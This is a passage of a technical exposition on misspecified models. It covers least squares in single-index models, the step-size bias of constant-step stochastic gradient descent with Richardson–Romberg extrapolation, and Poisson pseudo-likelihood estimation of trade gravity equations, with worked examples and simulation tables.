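Groeneboom (2018), in *The Lagrange approach in the monotone single index model*, gives a short derivation from here. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging gives Σμ⋆ = var(s)·b, so b = Σμ⋆/var(s). The minimiser μ† of the expected squared loss satisfies Σμ† = E[XY]. Since Y depends on X only through s, X can be replaced by its average given s:

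E[XY] = E[Ys]·b = (cov(Y, s)/var(s))·Σμ⋆.

Cancelling Σ leaves

μ† = cμ⋆, with c = cov(Y, s)/var(s).

The multiple c is the slope from regressing the response on the true index alone. For normal inputs, c equals the average slope δ* from the previous section.

Inputs satisfy the condition for every μ⋆ if their distribution is elliptically symmetric, meaning that a linear change of coordinates makes it invariant under rotation. Examples are the normal distribution and the heavier-tailed multivariate t. After this change of coordinates, a deviation perpendicular to the index direction is as likely as its mirror image, so the deviations average to zero at each value of s.

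The condition is strict, because independent inputs are elliptically symmetric only if they are normal. It can still hold for a particular μ⋆. For example, if the inputs are independent and identically distributed and have equal true weights, then by symmetry they all have the same mean given s, so least squares gets the direction right whatever their distribution.

For a general convex loss, the result follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. For any candidate u, the fitted sum X·u averages to (b·u)s given s and Y, and the parameter (b·u)μ⋆ produces exactly that sum. The expected loss of (b·u)μ⋆ is therefore no higher than that of u. If the risk is strongly convex, its unique minimiser must then be a multiple of μ⋆, so the direction part of Han's result also holds for elliptically symmetric inputs.

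### Finite samples, and a multiple of zero

Brillinger's result describes a fixed number of inputs and a growing sample. Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, gave error bounds for finite samples, including samples with fewer observations than inputs. They treat the part of the response that a line cannot fit, Y − cs, as noise. It is not independent of the inputs, but it is uncorrelated with them, which is enough for least squares. For normal inputs with identity covariance and an index of variance 1, their bound on the distance from the estimate to cμ⋆ is a constant times

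(√d·σ + η)/√n.

Here σ² is the average of (Y − cs)², η² is the average of (Y − cs)²s², and d is an effective dimension. If the user knows that only k of the p weights are nonzero and constrains the fit accordingly, d is of order k·log(p/k). For k = 10 and p = 10,000, k·log(p/k) is about 69.

The response curve can be unknown, random or discontinuous. When the data record only the sign of the index, c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 and σ² = η² ≈ 0.363. Plan and Vershynin also allow correlated normal inputs with an unknown covariance matrix. For the constraint to help fully, cμ⋆ must lie on the boundary of the allowed set, which is awkward in practice because the user has to tune the size of that set without knowing c.

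Balabdaoui, Durot and Jankowski (2016), in *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model*, studied response curves that never decrease. They proved that the normalised least-squares vector converges to the true direction at rate 1/√n, with normally distributed errors, if the inputs are continuous and elliptically symmetric and the curve is bounded and rises somewhere in the range of the index. Monotonicity guarantees that c is positive. If f is the response curve and s′ is an independent copy of s, then (f(s′) − f(s))(s′ − s) is never negative, and its average is 2cov(f(s), s).

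The multiple is zero when the response and the index are uncorrelated. This happens with any even response curve if the inputs are symmetric around zero, as with the cosine and phase retrieval earlier. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (2025) uses a nonconvex loss for phase retrieval and computes the starting point from the data with a spectral method. Shifting the inputs can make the direction recoverable by least squares. For example, if the response is the square of the index and the index is normal with mean 1, least squares with an intercept has c = 2.

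When the multiple is near zero, the theorem still holds but gives little help. In *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models*, Balabdaoui and Thanei (2016) simulated ten normal inputs with the response curve kz⁴ + z³/k, where z is the index. The estimated direction was good for small k and poor for large k. If the index has variance 1, the multiple is 3/k, and the quartic term acts as noise with standard deviation 9.8k. At k = 10, the multiple is 0.3 and the noise has standard deviation 98.

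### Two inputs and a clipped response

The direction can be wrong with only two inputs. Let X₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let X₂ be independent of X₁ and equal to 2 or −2 with probability 1/8 each and 0 otherwise. The true weights are (1, 1), and the response Y is X₁ + X₂ clipped to the interval from −1 to 1.

Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated, so the expected value of half the squared error is ½‖μ − E[XY]‖² plus a constant. This function has m = L = 1, the best possible conditioning, and its minimiser is (E[X₁Y], E[X₂Y]). The table lists the cases with X₁ = 1. The other three cases reverse all the signs and give the same products.

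| X₁ | X₂ | Chance | Sum | Y | X₁Y | X₂Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 1/16 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Doubling to include the mirrored cases,

E[X₁Y] = 2(3/8 + 1/16 − 1/16) = 0.75,
E[X₂Y] = 2(2/16 + 2/16) = 0.5.

The minimiser is (0.75, 0.5), while the true weights are (1, 1). The fit gives the first input one and a half times the weight of the second, and rescaling cannot make the two equal. With 10,000 observations, the gap of 0.25 between the fitted weights is about 29 standard errors, so a standard test would reject the true hypothesis that the weights are equal.

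Clipping changes the response only when the sum is 3 or −3, and in those cases X₂ is at its extreme while X₁ has its usual size. Without clipping, both averages would be 1. Clipping lowers the first by 0.25 and the second by 0.5.

The linearity condition would require the average of X₁ to be half the index, so 0.5 when the index is 1 and 1.5 when it is 3. The actual averages are 5/7 and 1. Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) show in *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs* that, in general, the minimiser equals cμ⋆ plus Σ⁻¹E[(Y − cs)X], and that the condition makes this second term zero. In *The Mismatch Principle*, Genzel and Kutyniok (2018) use the length of E[(Y − X·v)X] to measure how badly least squares misses a target v. For squared loss, this is the length of the gradient at v, which bounded the displacement earlier. When the inputs are uncorrelated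 with variance 1, it equals the distance from v to the minimiser. Here, the best target on the correct line is 0.625·(1, 1), where the mismatch is 0.177. One part of Genzel and Kutyniok's error bound shrinks as the sample grows, but another part is proportional to this mismatch and does not shrink.

These data don't determine the true weights, because weights of (1, 2) would produce the same clipped responses in all six cases. Balabdaoui and colleagues exclude discrete inputs for this reason. But the minimiser also has the wrong direction when the inputs are continuous. Suppose we add a normal variable with standard deviation 0.1 to each input and take the clipped sum of the new inputs as the response. The inputs now have a positive density everywhere, and a result in the same paper shows that this is enough to identify the direction even if the monotone link is unknown. The minimiser becomes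 (0.712, 0.485), and the ratio of the weights is still 1.47 instead of 1.

### Why many small weights restore the direction

Han's theorem covers these two non-normal inputs because they are independent, have mean 0 and variance 1, and are bounded, and therefore sub-Gaussian. The theorem requires a smooth curve and the clipped curve has corners, but rounding the corners slightly would barely move the minimiser. For normal inputs with the same true weights, the limit would be 0.520·(1, 1). The theorem does not guarantee that limit here because the 1/√p term in its error bound is not small at p = 2.

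The term arises because the formula for the limit uses an identity that is exact for normal variables but only approximate for a non-normal input Xⱼ. If Xⱼ has weight μⱼ, Han bounds the error using the second derivative of the response with respect to Xⱼ, which is proportional to μⱼ². When all the weights are about 1/√p, each of the limit's p coordinates is off by at most about 1/p, so the total error has length at most about 1/√p. When a few inputs have most of the weight, their errors don't shrink as p grows.

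The effect appears with four independent inputs distributed like X₁ and four like X₂. Each has a true weight of ½, so the index still has variance 2. Enumerating the cases gives the middle row of this table.

| Number of inputs | True weight of each | Fitted ÷ true weight, inputs like X₁ | Fitted ÷ true weight, inputs like X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.524 |
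| Limit of many | √(2/p) | 0.520 | 0.520 |

With eight inputs, the weights of the two kinds differ by a factor of 1.07 instead of 1.5, but the minimiser's length is still wrong by almost half. Adding a thousand independent inputs with mean zero and no effect on the response instead leaves the first two weights at 0.75 and 0.5, and the rest are zero.

### When a wrong scale matters

If the link is unknown, the length of μ⋆ has no meaning on its own. Doubling μ⋆ and stretching the response curve to match gives the same data, so people usually fix the length at 1 and estimate only the direction. A fitted vector that is wrong only in length then contains everything that can be learned about the parameter from the data.

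Even when the link is known, the correct direction is enough to rank items. If c is positive, cX·μ⋆ puts items in the same order as X·μ⋆, which is also the order of their expected responses if the response curve is increasing. Scaling by c also preserves decisions that depend only on whether the index is above zero, but it can change decisions that use a different threshold. An error in the direction can reverse a ranking. In the clipped example, a new item with inputs (0, 1.2) has a higher true index than one with inputs (1, 0), but its score under the fitted weights is lower (0.6 versus 0.75).

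Variable selection can succeed even when the direction is wrong. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, any input that does not affect the response gets a weight of exactly zero at the minimiser, as the thousand added inputs did. Genzel and Kutyniok therefore treat finding the relevant inputs as a separate goal from finding the direction. Selection can fail when the inputs are dependent. For example, if the response is s³ and an irrelevant input is a noisy copy of s³, the linear fit will use that input. An input that matters can also get zero weight, as happens with even responses.

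Predicting levels does require the right scale, as when the shrunken vector earlier gave a prediction of 0.427 instead of 0.683. With normal inputs, the fitted weights still predict the effect of a small change to the population that supplied the data, even when they are wrong as estimates of μ⋆, but they can mispredict the effect of a large change. Eftekhari and colleagues point out that each weight then equals the average partial effect of its input, which is the average rate at which the expected response changes with that input. Take the response 2Φ(s) − 1 from the previous section with |μ⋆| = 1, for which c = 0.564. Raising everyone's index by 0.1 raises the average response by 0.056, as the linear fit predicts. Raising everyone's index by 2 raises the average response by 0.843, while the linear fit predicts 1.128. After that large shift, a further 0.1 would add only 0.020, because most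 of the population is now on the flat part of the curve.

### Rescaling and estimating the link

If the link is known, one can keep the fitted direction and estimate the missing length. For normal inputs one can solve for the length, as before, or fit it as the only unknown by applying the link to the fitted index. Knowing one true weight also determines the scale. All of these corrections assume that the direction is right.

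Eftekhari and colleagues suggest checking that assumption by estimating the weights on one part of the sample and testing on another whether the average inputs are linear in the fitted index. They also point out that in some applications, such as compressed sensing, the experimenter chooses the inputs and can make them normally distributed.

If the link is unknown but monotone, Balabdaoui and colleagues propose splitting the sample. They estimate the direction by least squares on the first part. They then sort the observations in the second part by their fitted index and average neighbouring responses wherever they are out of order, which produces the best-fitting nondecreasing curve. Under their conditions, the estimated curve converges at rate n^(−1/3). The curve can predict levels, but it still relies on the direction from the first part.

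Fitting the direction and the monotone curve together avoids the linearity condition. Balabdaoui and colleagues prove that this joint least-squares fit converges to both at rate n^(−1/3) if the inputs have a suitable density on a bounded convex set and the curve meets some regularity conditions. However, the joint problem is not convex, and an exact search must check every ordering of the data that a direction can produce. The number of orderings grows like n^(2(p−1)), which is about 10¹² for 1,000 observations and three inputs. Groeneboom instead solves an equation for the direction, using a random-start search to find a good initial value. The resulting estimators converge at rate 1/√n, and one of them has the smallest possible asymptotic variance.

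Estimating the link can improve accuracy even where least squares converges to the right direction. Groeneboom simulated the response s³ plus standard normal noise, with three independent normal inputs, 200 observations and 1,000 repetitions. Linear regression did clearly worse than the methods that estimate the link, and worse still when the inputs were correlated. With independent inputs, linear regression converges to 3μ⋆, and the curvature that a linear fit misses adds 6 to the noise variance of 1. With n observations, the asymptotic variance of its direction estimate is 7/(9n) in each perpendicular direction, compared with 1/(27n) for the efficient method. Linear regression therefore needs about 21 times as many observations for the same accuracy.

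## Two biases in stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size

Each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes much less computation than a full-batch step because it uses only one or a few observations. With a constant step size, the resulting noise can make even the long-run average of the iterates differ from the minimiser. This step-size bias is separate from the displacement that a misaligned loss causes. Either can occur without the other, and correcting the step-size bias does not reduce the displacement.

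### Why the iterates keep moving

With one fresh observation Z per step, SGD follows

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ∇ℓ(θₜ, Zₜ₊₁).

At the minimiser θ† the expected gradient is zero, but the gradient for a single observation usually isn't, so an iterate that reaches θ† usually moves away at the next step. With half the squared error as the loss for the waiting times, the update is θₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)θₜ + γTₜ₊₁, which makes the iterate a weighted average of past waiting times, with the most weight on recent ones. At γ = 0.1 it eventually fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.229, and running longer does not reduce the fluctuations.

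Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, analyse the iterates as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on the past only through the current state. Consider two runs that start at different points but use the same observations. Suppose the risk is strongly convex with constant m, the loss for each observation is convex and smooth with constant L, and γ is below 2/L. Each step then multiplies the expected squared distance between the runs by at most

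1 − 2mγ(1 − γL/2).

The runs merge, so the influence of the starting point fades geometrically. The iterate's probability distribution converges to a single stationary distribution from any starting point, although the iterate itself does not converge to a point. In the waiting-time problem, m = L = 1 and the factor is exactly (1 − γ)², or 0.81 at γ = 0.1.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) use tools from nonlinear time series to prove a similar contraction under weaker conditions, which allow gradients with infinite variance. Their analysis also shows that noise can limit the step size more tightly than curvature does. For example, in linear regression with one standard normal input, full-batch gradient descent converges for any γ below 2, but the stationary distribution of SGD has a finite variance only if γ is below 2/3.

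### Where the average ends up

Single iterates are noisy, so users often report the average of many of them, which is called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. As the number of steps n grows, the average θ̄ₙ converges to θ_γ, the mean of the stationary distribution, with random error of order 1/√n.

To locate that mean, suppose θₜ already has the stationary distribution. Then θₜ₊₁ has it too, so the two have the same mean and the expected step between them is zero:

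E[∇R(θ)] = 0, with θ drawn from the stationary distribution.

If the risk is quadratic, its gradient is linear, so the average gradient over the iterates equals the gradient at their average. Therefore ∇R(θ_γ) = 0, and the mean θ_γ equals θ†. In the waiting-time problem, the average converges to 1 at any step size below 2, so the entire gap of 0.307 to the median is displacement.

For other risks the average gradient and the gradient at the average differ. In one dimension a Taylor expansion around θ† gives

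R′(θ) ≈ R″·(θ − θ†) + ½R‴·(θ − θ†)²,

with both derivatives on the right taken at θ†. Write V for the stationary average of (θ − θ†)². Averaging both sides and setting the result to zero gives

θ_γ − θ† ≈ −R‴V/(2R″).

V follows from the same stationarity argument. One step multiplies the distance to θ† by about 1 − γR″ and adds independent noise of variance γ²C, where C is the variance of the single-observation gradient at θ†. So V ≈ (1 − γR″)²V + γ²C, and for small γ this gives V ≈ γC/(2R″). Substituting,

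θ_γ − θ† ≈ −γR‴C/(4R″²).

The individual iterates are typically at a distance of order √γ from the minimiser, while their mean is off by an amount of order γ. The neglected terms are of order γ². In several dimensions the Hessian replaces R″, the array of third derivatives replaces R‴, and a covariance matrix replaces C. (In the 2018 version, the theorem of Dieuleveut and colleagues omits a factor of −½ that appears when one combines the equations in their proof.)

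If R‴ is positive, the risk is steeper to the right of the minimiser than to the left. Noise pushes the iterate equally in both directions, but the gradient returns it faster from the right, so the iterate spends more time on the left, which makes the bias negative.

Estimating a log-odds gives a case with step-size bias and no displacement. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.9, and the user fits the log-odds θ with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^θ) − yθ. This is maximum likelihood under a correct model, so the minimiser is the true value, ln 9 ≈ 2.197. There R″ = C = 0.09 and R‴ = −0.072, and the formula gives a bias of 0.2γ. At γ = 0.1 the average log-odds converges to about 2.217. (The logistic risk is strongly convex only on bounded intervals, but at small step sizes the iterates rarely go far enough for this to matter.)

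The average of the predicted probabilities has no bias. The expected gradient, E[1/(1 + e^(−θ))] − 0.9, is zero at stationarity, so averaging the predictions along the run gives 0.9. Averaging the parameter first and then predicting gives about 0.902.

The error of an averaged run therefore splits into three parts:

θ̄ₙ − θ⋆ = (θ̄ₙ − θ_γ) + (θ_γ − θ†) + (θ† − θ⋆).

More steps shrink θ̄ₙ − θ_γ, and a smaller step size shrinks the step-size bias θ_γ − θ†. Neither affects the displacement θ† − θ⋆. This decomposition assumes that each step uses a fresh observation, so optimisation error and sampling error shrink together as n grows. If SGD draws repeatedly from one fixed sample, the iterates fluctuate around that sample's minimiser θ̂, and the sampling error θ̂ − θ† is again a separate term.

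### Extrapolating to a step size of zero

A smaller step size reduces the bias but makes progress from the starting point slower. Dieuleveut and colleagues borrow a trick from numerical analysis, Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, that avoids some of this trade-off. Run SGD twice, with step sizes γ and 2γ, and combine the averages:

2θ̄ₙ(γ) − θ̄ₙ(2γ).

If the stationary means at step sizes γ and 2γ are θ† + γΔ and θ† + 2γΔ, up to terms of order γ², then doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels γΔ. This is the same as drawing a straight line through the two averages and taking its value at step size zero. The user does not need to know R‴ or C.

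They tried this on synthetic logistic regressions with ten million observations and 4 or 12 dimensions. The errors at a constant step size stopped falling after a while, at a level that depended on γ. Halving γ lowered that level by a factor of about 2 for single iterates and about 4 for averages. Those are the factors the theory predicts for squared errors, since the squared distance is of order γ for a single iterate and γ² for the mean. The extrapolated estimate levelled off much lower. In the early iterations it also did much better than SGD with a step size decreasing like 1/√n, because the influence of the start faded faster. A combination of three runs,

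(8/3)θ̄ₙ(γ) − 2θ̄ₙ(2γ) + (1/3)θ̄ₙ(4γ),

also cancels the γ² term, and its error did not level off within the experiment.

The two runs should use the same observations in the same order. The largest noise term in the average does not depend on the step size, as *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues, 2024) points out. With shared observations, the combination contains twice that term minus the same term, so the noise is unchanged, whereas independent observations would make its variance 4 + 1 = 5 times as large.

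They also work out how much extrapolation helps when the user knows the number of steps in advance and tunes γ to it. With or without extrapolation, the leading term of the root-mean-square error is of order 1/√n with the best possible constant, so extrapolation improves only the next term. For the plain average, that term includes a bias of order γ and a noise contribution of order 1/(n√γ), and the best choice, γ = n^(−2/3), makes both of order n^(−2/3). Extrapolation lowers their bound on the bias to order γ^(3/2), so the user can take the larger step γ = n^(−1/2), and the term falls to order n^(−3/4). At a million steps, ignoring constants, the leading term is 0.001 and extrapolation reduces the next term from 0.0001 to about 0.00003. So a user who can tune γ this way gains little, and extrapolation matters more when γ is fixed at a larger value and n keeps growing.

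Their numerical check supports the n^(−3/4) rate but doesn't test the cancellation of the bias. It uses the risk θ² + cos θ with symmetric noise. The third derivative of that risk is sin θ, which is zero at the minimiser, so plain averaging has no first-order bias for extrapolation to remove in this example.

Li and colleagues extend the expansion, proving that the bias equals γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ plus a remainder of order at most γ^(5/2). Suitably combining the estimates from three step sizes therefore leaves only the remainder. They also construct confidence intervals that the user can update as each observation arrives, but these can need very long runs to approach their nominal coverage. In 500 simulated linear regressions at step size 0.025, the basic version of a nominal 95% interval covered its target 28% of the time after 5,000 steps and 91% after 100,000. For logistic regression at the same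 step size, coverage was 18% after 50,000 steps and 90% after a million. A refined variance estimate raised coverage in the longer runs to 95% for linear regression and 91% for logistic regression.

Those coverage figures are for the stationary mean of the extrapolated run, which is close to the minimiser θ† but not necessarily to the true parameter.

### Dependent observations and nonconvex risks

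The result for quadratic risks assumes that successive observations are independent. In reinforcement learning, they often come from a Markov chain instead. Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, find that with Markov chain observations the average generally has a bias proportional to the step size, even when the update is linear in the parameter.

This can arise in least squares with one input when the inputs alternate between calm and volatile stretches. If the response is linear and its errors are independent of the inputs, the stationary mean is still the minimiser. But if the response levels off for large inputs, the residual at the minimiser depends on the size of the input. Recent residuals have moved the current iterate, and they also help predict the size of the next input, which determines how strongly the next step pulls the iterate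 back. The strength of the pull is therefore correlated with the direction of the iterate's error, and the stationary mean shifts away from the minimiser by an amount of order γ. In this problem, the wrong model causes the displacement, and it also causes the step-size bias in combination with the dependence between inputs.

The waiting-time update does not have this problem because its noise is additive. A new waiting time shifts the iterate but does not change how strongly the step pulls it back, so the stationary mean is E[T] even if the waiting times are dependent. Lauand and colleagues prove more generally that, with additive noise, the gradient of the risk, averaged along the run, tends to zero. They argue that a constant step size may therefore be preferable in many optimisation problems. They recommend a decreasing step size for reinforcement learning, where the bias is typically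 of order γ with or without averaging.

Strong convexity is not necessary for a stationary distribution either. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proves that there is exactly one if the risk grows at least quadratically far from the centre, the noise is suitably spread out and the step size γ is small enough. The paper's example of such a risk is x² + 10 sin x, which has two local minima, near −1.31 and 3.84. The stationary distribution gives some weight to the region around each. The paper's bound on the bias shrinks with γ only under additional conditions on the shape of the risk near its stationary points. Straight-line extrapolation to a step size of zero therefore depends on more than the existence of a stationary distribution.

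### A minimiser at 0.30 and a truth at 0

To see both errors in one run, suppose the true parameter is 0, the minimiser of the population risk is 0.30, and R″ = R‴ = C = 1 at the minimiser. A risk with second derivative 1 + ½ sin(2(θ − 0.3)) has these derivatives at 0.30. Its second derivative lies between ½ and 3/2 everywhere, so the risk is strongly convex and smooth. The formula gives a step-size bias of −γ/4, and the table includes only this first-order term.

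| Method | Limit of the average | Distance from the minimiser | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, γ = 0.2 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| SGD, γ = 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| SGD, γ = 0.05 | 0.2875 | 0.0125 | 0.2875 |
| Extrapolation from 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Extrapolation gives 2 × 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.30. This estimate is closer to the minimiser, as intended, but further from the true parameter than the estimate from either run. Reducing the step size has the same effect more gradually.

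The average of 10,000 iterates has a standard error of about 0.01. At γ = 0.1, this average would be about 2.5 standard errors from the minimiser and 27 from the true parameter.

Extrapolation moves the estimate away from the truth here only because the two errors have opposite signs. If the truth were 0.6, extrapolation would reduce the distance to the truth from 0.325 to 0.30. By the formula, the errors would cancel at γ = 1.2, but that is far too large for a small-step approximation. Choosing this γ would also require knowing the displacement, which the user could then subtract directly.

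In the simulations of Li and colleagues, the penalty added to the loss shifts the estimate much more than the constant step size does. The penalty, 0.005‖θ‖², makes the logistic loss strongly convex. With a single standard normal input and a true weight of 1, it moves the minimiser to about 0.94. At a step size of 0.025, the step-size bias is only about 0.004, in the opposite direction. Extrapolation removes the step-size bias but leaves the shift of about 0.06 caused by the penalty. Their intervals can still reach the right coverage because their target is the minimiser of the penalised loss.

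### What changing the step size can detect

A user can check for step-size bias by running SGD at two or more step sizes on the same observations. If the averages differ by more than their random error, at least one of them has not converged to the minimiser. Li and colleagues suggest a way to examine a range of step sizes with less computation, which is to compute the final iterate at a few of them and interpolate with a smooth curve. In a logistic regression with two inputs, the curve closely matched separate runs at step sizes from 0.05 to 0.95.

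The same check cannot detect displacement. In the waiting-time problem, runs with γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 agree in the long run whether the user wants the mean or the median, because the update uses the loss and the data but not the user's goal. To detect it, the user needs information from outside the run, such as a model of how the data arise or a direct measurement of the quantity they want.

Larger batches also do not change the displacement. Averaging the gradients of b independent observations at each step divides C by b, and the step-size bias falls by the same factor. Full-batch gradient descent on the population risk has C = 0, so it has no step-size bias for any step size at which it converges. Han's theorem concerns full-batch gradient descent, so SGD noise does not contribute to the wrong limit it describes.

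## Trade flows: a wrong likelihood that aims right and a least-squares fit that aims wrong

The examples so far used constructed data with a known true parameter, but economists have met the same problem in international trade data. For decades they minimized a strongly convex loss, and changing the loss altered their conclusions about distance, colonial history and trade agreements. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2006) argued in *The Log of Gravity* that the customary least-squares fit converges to the wrong parameters. They proposed a replacement based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts, although trade flows do not follow that distribution.

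### The gravity equation in logs

The gravity equation, which goes back to Jan Tinbergen's work in 1962, borrows its form from Newton's law. Exports T from one country to another depend on the two countries' GDPs, Y₁ and Y₂, and on the distance D between them:

T = α₀ · Y₁^α₁ · Y₂^α₂ · D^α₃ · η.

The error factor η is random and has mean 1 whatever the GDPs and the distance. The exponents are elasticities, so if α₃ = −1, a 1% increase in distance lowers average exports by about 1%.

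Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln T = ln α₀ + α₁ ln Y₁ + α₂ ln Y₂ + α₃ ln D + ln η.

Most studies dropped the country pairs with no trade, since zero has no logarithm, and fitted this line by least squares. The expected squared error is strongly convex if no regressor is an exact linear combination of the others, so the fit has only one solution.

Least squares converges to the true elasticities if the average of ln η is the same for all country pairs. Assuming that η has mean 1 does not ensure this. The logarithm is concave, so the more widely η is spread around 1, the lower the average of ln η. If trade is more erratic between distant pairs than close ones, ln η is lower on average at long distances, and this difference biases the estimated effect of distance.

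### How the slope moves

One regressor is enough to calculate the effect. Let y = exp(βx)·η, and suppose ln η is normal with variance a + bx, which must be positive over the range of x. A variable whose logarithm is normal with mean k and variance v has mean exp(k + v/2), so η has mean 1 only if k = −v/2. Therefore

E[ln y | x] = βx − (a + bx)/2 = −a/2 + (β − b/2)x.

This is an exact straight line, so the slope from least squares on ln y converges to β − b/2 whatever the distribution of x. With β = 1 and b = 0.6, the limit is 0.7. If b = 0, the slope converges to β and only the intercept is wrong, converging to −a/2 instead of 0.

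Suppose x is 1 for the 20% of country pairs with a trade agreement and 0 for the rest, with a = 0.4. The agreement multiplies average exports by e, an increase of 172%, but the log fit's estimate of this factor converges to e^0.7, an increase of 101%. The curvature of the loss lies between m = 0.15 and L = 1.05, so gradient descent reaches this estimate quickly.

The slope of 0.7 is correct for *median* exports. The median of a log-normal variable is the exponential of its average logarithm, so the agreement multiplies median exports by e^0.7. Squared error on the logs therefore gives the median to a user who wants the mean, the reverse of the waiting-time problem. The agreement can even raise average exports while lowering median exports, as it does when b = 2.4. Santos Silva and Tenreyro take the gravity equation to describe the mean, partly because so many country pairs have no trade that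 the median is often zero.

### The Poisson pseudo-likelihood

A Poisson distribution with mean μ gives a count y the probability e^(−μ)μ^y/y!. Set μ = exp(βx), take minus the logarithm and drop the term without β. The resulting loss is

ℓ(β; x, y) = exp(βx) − y·βx.

This is the matching loss from the earlier regression examples, with the exponential function as its link. Its expected gradient, E[(exp(βx) − y)x], is zero at the true β if the average of y given x is exp(βx). For this to hold, y doesn't have to be an integer, have a variance equal to its mean or follow any particular distribution. It can also be zero, because the loss doesn't take the logarithm of y.

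In the trade-agreement example, a Poisson fit with an intercept reproduces each group's average exports. The estimated slope equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages and converges to 1.

Econometricians call a likelihood that serves as a loss in this way, without describing the data, a pseudo-likelihood. The Poisson result is a case of a general theorem that Christian Gourieroux, Alain Monfort and Alain Trognon published in 1984. It covers linear exponential families, whose log-density has the form

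ln p(y; μ) = A(μ) + B(y) + C(μ)y, where μ is the mean.

The derivative with respect to μ is A′(μ) + C′(μ)y. It averages to zero under the family's own distribution, so A′(μ) = −C′(μ)μ, and the derivative equals C′(μ)(y − μ). Its expectation is therefore zero at the true mean under any distribution with that mean, whether or not the distribution belongs to the family. The converse of the theorem also holds, so only families of this form give the correct mean parameters for every such distribution. The log-normal density behind the customary fit does not have this form, because it depends on ln y instead of y.

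A companion paper, *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984), applied the theory to Poisson models with an added disturbance and obtained consistent estimators without specifying the disturbance's distribution.

With μ = exp(βx), the best-known members of the class differ only in how they weight the residual:

| Pseudo-likelihood | Variance it assumes | Gradient in β |
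|---|---|---|
| Normal (nonlinear least squares) | Constant | −μ(y − μ)x |
| Poisson | Proportional to μ | −(y − μ)x |
| Gamma | Proportional to μ² | −(y − μ)x/μ |

All of these estimators converge to the true β if the mean is specified correctly. A wrong assumption about the variance makes the estimate noisier but doesn't change the value it converges to.

The Poisson loss is convex but not strongly convex, because its curvature vanishes as the fitted means approach zero, so a minimiser may not exist. If no pair with a certain characteristic trades, the fit keeps improving as that characteristic's coefficient goes to minus infinity. Santos Silva and Tenreyro (2021) report in *The Log of Gravity at 15* that current software detects and handles such cases. The log fit, which drops every zero, has the stronger convexity guarantee but converges to the wrong slope.

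### Simulations with a known answer

To compare the methods, Santos Silva and Tenreyro generated 10,000 data sets of 1,000 observations each. The mean of y was exp(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ was standard normal and x₂ was 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The error factor was log-normal with mean 1, and its variance followed one of four patterns. The table gives the average error in the estimated coefficient of x₁, whose true value is 1, with the standard error in brackets.

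| Variance of y given the inputs | Least squares on ln y | Poisson | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 (0.039) | 0.000 (0.016) | 0.000 (0.008) |
| μ | 0.211 (0.030) | 0.000 (0.019) | 0.000 (0.033) |
| μ² | 0.000 (0.032) | −0.005 (0.091) | 0.235 (3.066) |
| μ + exp(x₂)μ² | 0.133 (0.039) | −0.007 (0.103) | 0.351 (7.516) |

The derivation above explains the log fit's errors. If the variance of y grows more slowly than μ², the relative spread of y shrinks as μ rises, so b is negative and the estimated slope is too high. Averaging the slope of E[ln η] over the simulated inputs gives biases of 0.39 and 0.21 for the first two patterns, matching the table. When the variance is μ², the relative spread is constant and the log fit gives the right slope. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimator for that pattern, and the Poisson estimate is nearly three times as variable.

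Nonlinear least squares converges to the true coefficient in all four cases, but its estimates from 1,000 observations are useless in the last two, because its gradient gives the most weight to observations with large means, which in those two cases are also the noisiest.

Gamma pseudo-likelihood did very well in these runs, and its estimates varied much less than Poisson's in the last two. Santos Silva and Tenreyro preferred Poisson because of a further experiment, in which they rounded y to the nearest integer to imitate official statistics. Rounding turned many small values into zeros and raised the gamma bias to between 0.11 and 0.17, while the Poisson bias stayed near 0.02. Least squares on ln(y + 1), a popular way of keeping zeros, had errors between −0.38 and −0.52 with or without rounding.

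### Trade in 1990

They then applied the methods to exports among 136 countries in 1990. Of the 18,360 ordered pairs, only 9,613 had any trade. They estimated one version of the equation with GDP and other characteristics of each country, and another with a separate constant for every exporter and every importer instead. These constants absorb everything specific to a country.

| Coefficient | Log fit | Poisson | Log fit, country constants | Poisson, country constants |
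|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of exporter's GDP | 0.94 | 0.73 | – | – |
| Log of distance | −1.17 | −0.78 | −1.35 | −0.75 |
| Colonial tie | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Trade agreement | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

With country constants, doubling the distance lowers exports by 61% in the log fit and 41% in the Poisson fit. A colonial tie nearly doubles trade in the log fit, but its Poisson estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without country constants, the estimated effect of a trade agreement is 63% in the log fit and 20% in the Poisson fit, but with them the Poisson estimate is larger.

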